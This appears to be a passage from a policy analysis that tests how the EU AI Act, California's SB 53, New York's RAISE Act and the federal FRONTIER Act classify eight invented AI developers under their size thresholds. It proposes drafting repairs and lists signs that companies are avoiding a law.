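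Most critics thought the draft too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would need a court order to block a dangerous model. Hashim also called the draft remarkably rigid. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and because it overrides state laws, only Congress could strengthen it. Anthropic's framework recommends that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with limits on its discretion. A bill that gave Commerce no power to change its standards would fit poorly with that recommendation.

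Cimino's reply dealt mainly with these critics. Cimino wrote that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and that the definition of catastrophic risk, which came from California law, probably needed another look. The framework's financial test comes closest to answering Sacks. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since any version would cover it and a wider law would add costs for some of its rivals. Still, its proposal handles coverage better than the state laws do, because it lowers the compute threshold and accepts spending as an alternative to revenue. The proposal's main fault is that it places no duties on anyone below the financial test.

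## Testing a draft rule on eight developers

Most faults in a size threshold come from how its definitions combine, so a drafter who reads each definition separately tends to miss them. An easy way to find these faults is to invent a few developers with exact figures and classify each one as a court would.

1. Before reading the definitions, write down which duties each developer should owe. Otherwise, whatever the draft produces starts to look reasonable.
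2. Have two people classify every developer separately, using only the text. If they disagree, mark the result unclear, however confident each of them is.
3. Copy out the words that decided each hard result.
4. For each wrong result, find the part at fault: the measure, the joining word (AND or OR), the aggregation rule or the exemption.
5. Write a one-sentence repair, name who would newly owe duties under it, and classify all the developers again.
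6. Move the figures forward three years and repeat.

The first step is hard because sponsors may not agree on the aim. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, officials must set thresholds that "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk." Representative Obernolte, its sponsor, told Ripon Advance that the act focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models." A small company with a dangerous model fits the first description but arguably not the second.

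### The eight developers

All the figures are invented. The last column follows the first of those two aims and takes ability to pay into account.

| Developer | Training compute (operations) | Revenue last year | AI spending over 36 months | Ownership | Duties it should owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 1.5 × 10^27 | $30 billion | $60 billion | Listed company | Heaviest tier |
| No-sales lab | 4 × 10^26 | $5 million, its first | $2 billion | Venture funds, none in control | Heavier tier |
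| Carmaker | 8 × 10^25 | $150 billion | $3 billion | Listed company | Heavier tier |
| Distiller | 7 × 10^24, starting from an open model of 8 × 10^24 | $3 million | $20 million | Founders | Registration and a government test |
| Modifier | 2 × 10^25, added to an open model of 9 × 10^25 | $15 million | $40 million | Venture funds, none in control | Lighter tier |
| Twin labs | 6 × 10^25 each, on one shared model | None; parent has $5 billion | $700 million and $600 million | One parent owns both directly | Heavier tier |
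| Foreign lab | 3 × 10^26, open weights | $200 million | $1.5 billion | Founders; no American office | Heavier tier |
| Universities | 1.2 × 10^26, open weights | $3 billion each, mostly from hospitals | $150 million | Four equal partners | Lighter tier |

The distiller's teacher is a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The universities are private universities in New York and Boston and state universities in California and Texas. The established lab is a control, since a draft that gets it wrong has a basic error.

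### How four laws classify them

In the table, "light" means transparency and incident reports, and "heavy" adds a safety framework and the other duties of large developers. "Systemic" means the EU duties for models with systemic risk, and "ordinary" means the basic EU duties for general-purpose models. A question mark means the text is unclear.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
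|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Systemic | Heavy | Heavy | Very large |
| No-sales lab | Systemic | Light | Light | Light: "both" |
| Carmaker | Systemic, but open to challenge | None | None | None |
| Distiller | ? Ordinary or systemic: "weight initialisation" | None | None | None |
| Modifier | None: "greater than a third" | ? Probably none: "the person has used" | ? Probably light: "has trained" |
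| Twin labs | Systemic | ? None or heavy: "the person has used" | Heavy: "acting in concert" | ? Light or large: "through an intermediary" |
| Foreign lab | Systemic | Light | Light: "operating in whole or in part" | ? Light or large: "in interstate or foreign commerce" |
| Universities | ? None or systemic: "in the course of a commercial activity" | ? None, light or heavy: "person" has no definition | ? None or heavy: "nongovernmental" | Light |

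Ten of the 32 results are unclear. Six of the ten depend on who counts as the developer, and none depends on where a threshold is set.

### The words that decide the hard results

**No-sales lab.** This lab has spent twice the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for the large tier but earned only a tenth of the revenue threshold. It falls outside the tier because the bill requires a developer to meet both. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan joins the two tests with "plus," which could be misread as adding the amounts together, but the bill's wording is unambiguous.

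**Modifier.** The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model under all three American texts. The open model's developer used 9 × 10^25 of them and the modifier used 2 × 10^25. Under the "has used" wording on Counsel Stack, neither is therefore a frontier developer, unless a court counts the original run as the modifier's own. The federal wording, "has trained," probably covers the modifier. In Europe, the modifier would have needed to use more than 3 × 10^25 operations to become a provider.

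**Twin labs.** Gluck describes the scope of SB 53 and RAISE as identical, apart from New York's university exemption and its requirement of a link to the state. The laws also differ in how they treat the twin labs. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert." Two labs that train one model for one owner fit that description, so New York would treat them as a single developer and add the parent's $5 billion. SB 53 has no such definition, so it may cover neither lab.

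**Universities.** The same New York definition covers only nongovernmental organizations, so the two state universities probably fall outside the act. The exemption for academic research is limited to institutions "in New York state," so it applies to the New York partner but not to the Boston university, which supplied a quarter of the computing. The Boston university could owe a safety framework because of its hospital's revenue if the partners count as a group, but otherwise it owes nothing.

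California's result depends on who counts as the "person." If the four universities are separate persons, each used 3 × 10^25 operations and has no obligations. If the person is a consortium with no revenue of its own, it is in the lighter tier. If a court treated one university as the developer of the whole model, that university would be in the heavier tier. The European result depends on whether publishing the weights for free happens "in the course of a commercial activity." The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market, but it doesn't discuss a university that sells nothing.

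**Foreign lab.** If all its spending counts, this lab exceeds both of the FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds. But the bill counts only spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce," and American law usually uses "foreign commerce" for trade between the United States and another country. Salaries and electricity that the lab pays for at home may not count. If only $400 million of its $1.5 billion in spending went to American chips and cloud services, it would be in the lighter tier.

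European law covers the lab more firmly. Because its model has systemic risk, the lab must also appoint an EU representative even though it publishes its weights. The lab can avoid these obligations only by excluding the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way." A company that builds the model into a product and sells the product in Europe then becomes the provider instead. A ten-person app maker could therefore owe the systemic-risk duties for a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

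**Carmaker.** The carmaker trained its model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. It can contest the European result by showing that its model lacks capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models." The Commission doesn't treat that as a fixed level, and the leading developers now train with about twelve times as much compute, so the carmaker has a reasonable argument. It must still meet its obligations while the Commission decides. It can't win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

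**Distiller.** The Commission doesn't count the compute behind a distillation teacher, but it does count the compute behind existing weights that a developer starts from. With the open model included, the student's total is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European systemic-risk threshold. But under the Commission's separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model, only the added compute counts. The distiller added 7 × 10^24 operations, which is more than a third of the open model's compute and so makes it a provider, but is below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines don't specify which approach applies.

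The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the only American provision written with such models in mind. An order against the teacher model also applies to models that someone later trains "in substantial part" on its outputs. But the order binds only the teacher's developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, so it could cover an unrelated start-up's model without binding the start-up.

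### Faults and repairs

| Developer | Fault | One-sentence repair | Who would newly owe duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-sales lab | Joining word | Delete the revenue condition from the federal large tier, and in the states accept $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months as an alternative to revenue. | Well-funded labs with few or no sales, including nonprofit ones |
| Carmaker | Measure | Treat as a frontier developer anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and, with affiliates, has spent $1 billion on AI in 36 months. | Large companies outside the AI industry that train mid-sized general models |
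| Distiller | Measure | Require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on a frontier model's outputs, to register it and let the regulator test it. | Small firms that distill with the teacher's permission |
| Modifier | Aggregation rule | If a modification of more than 10^25 operations takes a model past the threshold and nobody else owes duties for it, the modifier owes them. | Firms that heavily retrain open models just under the line |
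| Twin labs | Aggregation rule | Count toward a developer's compute whatever its affiliates used to train the same model, and count directly owned companies as affiliates. | Corporate groups with several small labs, and funds that control one |
| Foreign lab | Measure | Count AI spending wherever the developer paid it. | Foreign labs with a small American business |
| Universities | Exemption | Give every university or group of universities the lighter duties, wherever it is and whoever runs it, unless a company mainly funds the work. | State universities and New York's private ones |

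The universities' repair would also end New York's separate exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. The repair would spare the Boston university the heavier duties, which it could otherwise owe because it runs a hospital.

Fixing one developer's classification can make another's wrong, so the procedure classifies everyone again. Changing "both" to "either" would fix the result for the no-sales lab, but it would also put any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years in the large tier. Each of the universities takes in that much within a week, so they would move from the lighter tier to a yearly audit. Deleting the revenue condition instead would keep them in the lighter tier, because they have spent only $150 million on AI.

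The modifier added 2 × 10^25 operations, so it would not count as a developer under a rule that set the cutoff at a third of the original compute or 3 × 10^25 operations, whichever is lower. Both figures come to 3 × 10^25 here. Lowering the cutoff for everyone could bring the modifier in, but it would also cover many firms whose starting model already has a responsible developer. The fix in the table applies only when a frontier model would otherwise have no responsible developer.

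The carmaker's repair would also cover the twin labs under SB 53, since each lab passed 10^25 operations and together they spent $1.3 billion. A legislature that adopted this repair would not need California's aggregation rule for the twin labs, but it would still need an aggregation rule for two unrelated partners that spend less.

Reviving New York's old distillation clause would not be a good fix for the distiller's case, because whether the clause applied would depend on the price of renting chips. The clause had a $5 million cost test (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The distiller's run cost about $4.9 million at $1.80 per chip-hour and about $8.2 million at $3.

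The foreign lab's repair fixes the classification, but collecting a penalty from a lab with no American assets would be as hard as before.

### The same developers in 2029

The next test leaves the laws unchanged and moves three developers forward three years. It assumes the no-sales lab triples its revenue every year and keeps spending at the same rate. The carmaker and the distiller spend the same amount on each training run as before, which buys about 2.7 times as many operations in late 2029 on the price trend Heim and Koessler cite.

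| Developer | Figures in 2029 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No-sales lab | $135 million revenue | Large under the FRONTIER Act by January 2029; still light under the state laws |
| Carmaker | 2.2 × 10^26 operations | Heavy under the state laws and large under the FRONTIER Act |
| Distiller | 1.9 × 10^25 operations, not counting the open model | Clearly above the European threshold; still no American duties |

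The federal bill misclassifies the no-sales lab only until the lab's revenue over three years passes $50 million, during 2028. The state laws would keep it in the lighter tier until 2032, after its revenue for 2031 reaches $1.2 billion. If the lab never sells anything, it stays misclassified under both.

The carmaker will cross the American threshold in about eight months without deciding to. That could correct its result before a new law took effect, but ignoring the result would be a mistake, because by then a firm with a smaller budget will be training a better model just below the line. In Europe, the carmaker's argument for an exemption may get stronger over time. If the leaders' training runs grow faster than chips get cheaper, the carmaker will fall further behind "the most advanced models."

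At a constant budget, the distiller's own compute would not pass the American threshold until about 2034, even as its students become more capable. On the central estimate of progress in training methods, its 2029 student would match a model trained from scratch in 2026 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, before counting any advantage from distillation. Even on the slow estimate, the figure is about 1.1 × 10^26.

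### The order of checks

The results above suggest checking the numbers near the end, because an error in deciding who counts as the developer changes every later answer. Legislators tend to argue about the numbers first.

1. **The developer.** Try the definition on a partnership, a state body and a company that modifies someone else's model. Every frontier model should have at least one responsible developer.
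2. **The compute count.** Check which stages of training count, and whose computing.
3. **Affiliates.** Try a company that the parent owns directly, one it owns through a holding company, and one it sold last month.
4. **Joining words.** Try a developer that is far above one threshold and close to zero on the other.
5. **Exemptions.** Find the most dangerous developer that qualifies and the most harmless one that just fails to.
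6. **Territory.** Try a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download, and see whether its duties pass to a customer.
7. **Terms and cross-references.** Look up every one. RAISE sets a daily penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without a filing, but it never defines that term. The Commission's guidelines refer several times to a threshold in paragraph 60 that is actually in paragraph 63.
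8. **Penalties.** Check that someone can enforce the duties against each tier. The no-sales lab and the foreign lab owe reports in California and New York, but the attorneys general can't seek penalties from developers of their size.
9. **The numbers,** with today's figures and then with figures for three years ahead.

### Signs that developers are avoiding a law

Once a law is in force, official records will show only some of the avoidance. A private company that files with New York's office as a large frontier developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, which should help to trace a lab that changed hands. But only large developers file, so a company that has split itself into small ones won't appear. The office can adopt further reporting rules, which it could use to ask frontier developers in the lighter tier for their compute and ownership,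 but it probably can't question a company that claims to be below the compute threshold. From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report recommending any changes to the act, which would be a natural place to describe a pattern of avoidance.

A reviewer should look for these patterns:

- Several developers report training compute of 8 or 9 × 10^25 and hardly any report between 1 and 2 × 10^26. One such figure may reflect a budget.
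- A developer releases many more models than it publishes transparency reports, perhaps by calling each release a minor update.
- Companies give finished models to partners for "developing or evaluating," which the American definitions don't count as deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a growing number of confidential deployments would deserve the same attention, because a developer can delay publishing its report on them.
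- A lab disappears from New York's list although its business hasn't shrunk, or its parent sells part of it shortly before a training run or the end of the year.
- Licenses for open models start to exclude Europe.
- Universities begin to train frontier models with company money.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so one alone justifies a question but not a penalty. Two together, such as a change of ownership and a training run that stopped just short of the threshold, would justify asking for the training logs.

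A lack of incident reports is harder to interpret. Years without a report would be unsurprising in California and New York, where the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. But if dozens of frontier developers reported no unauthorized access for several years under the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, some of them probably weren't reporting it.
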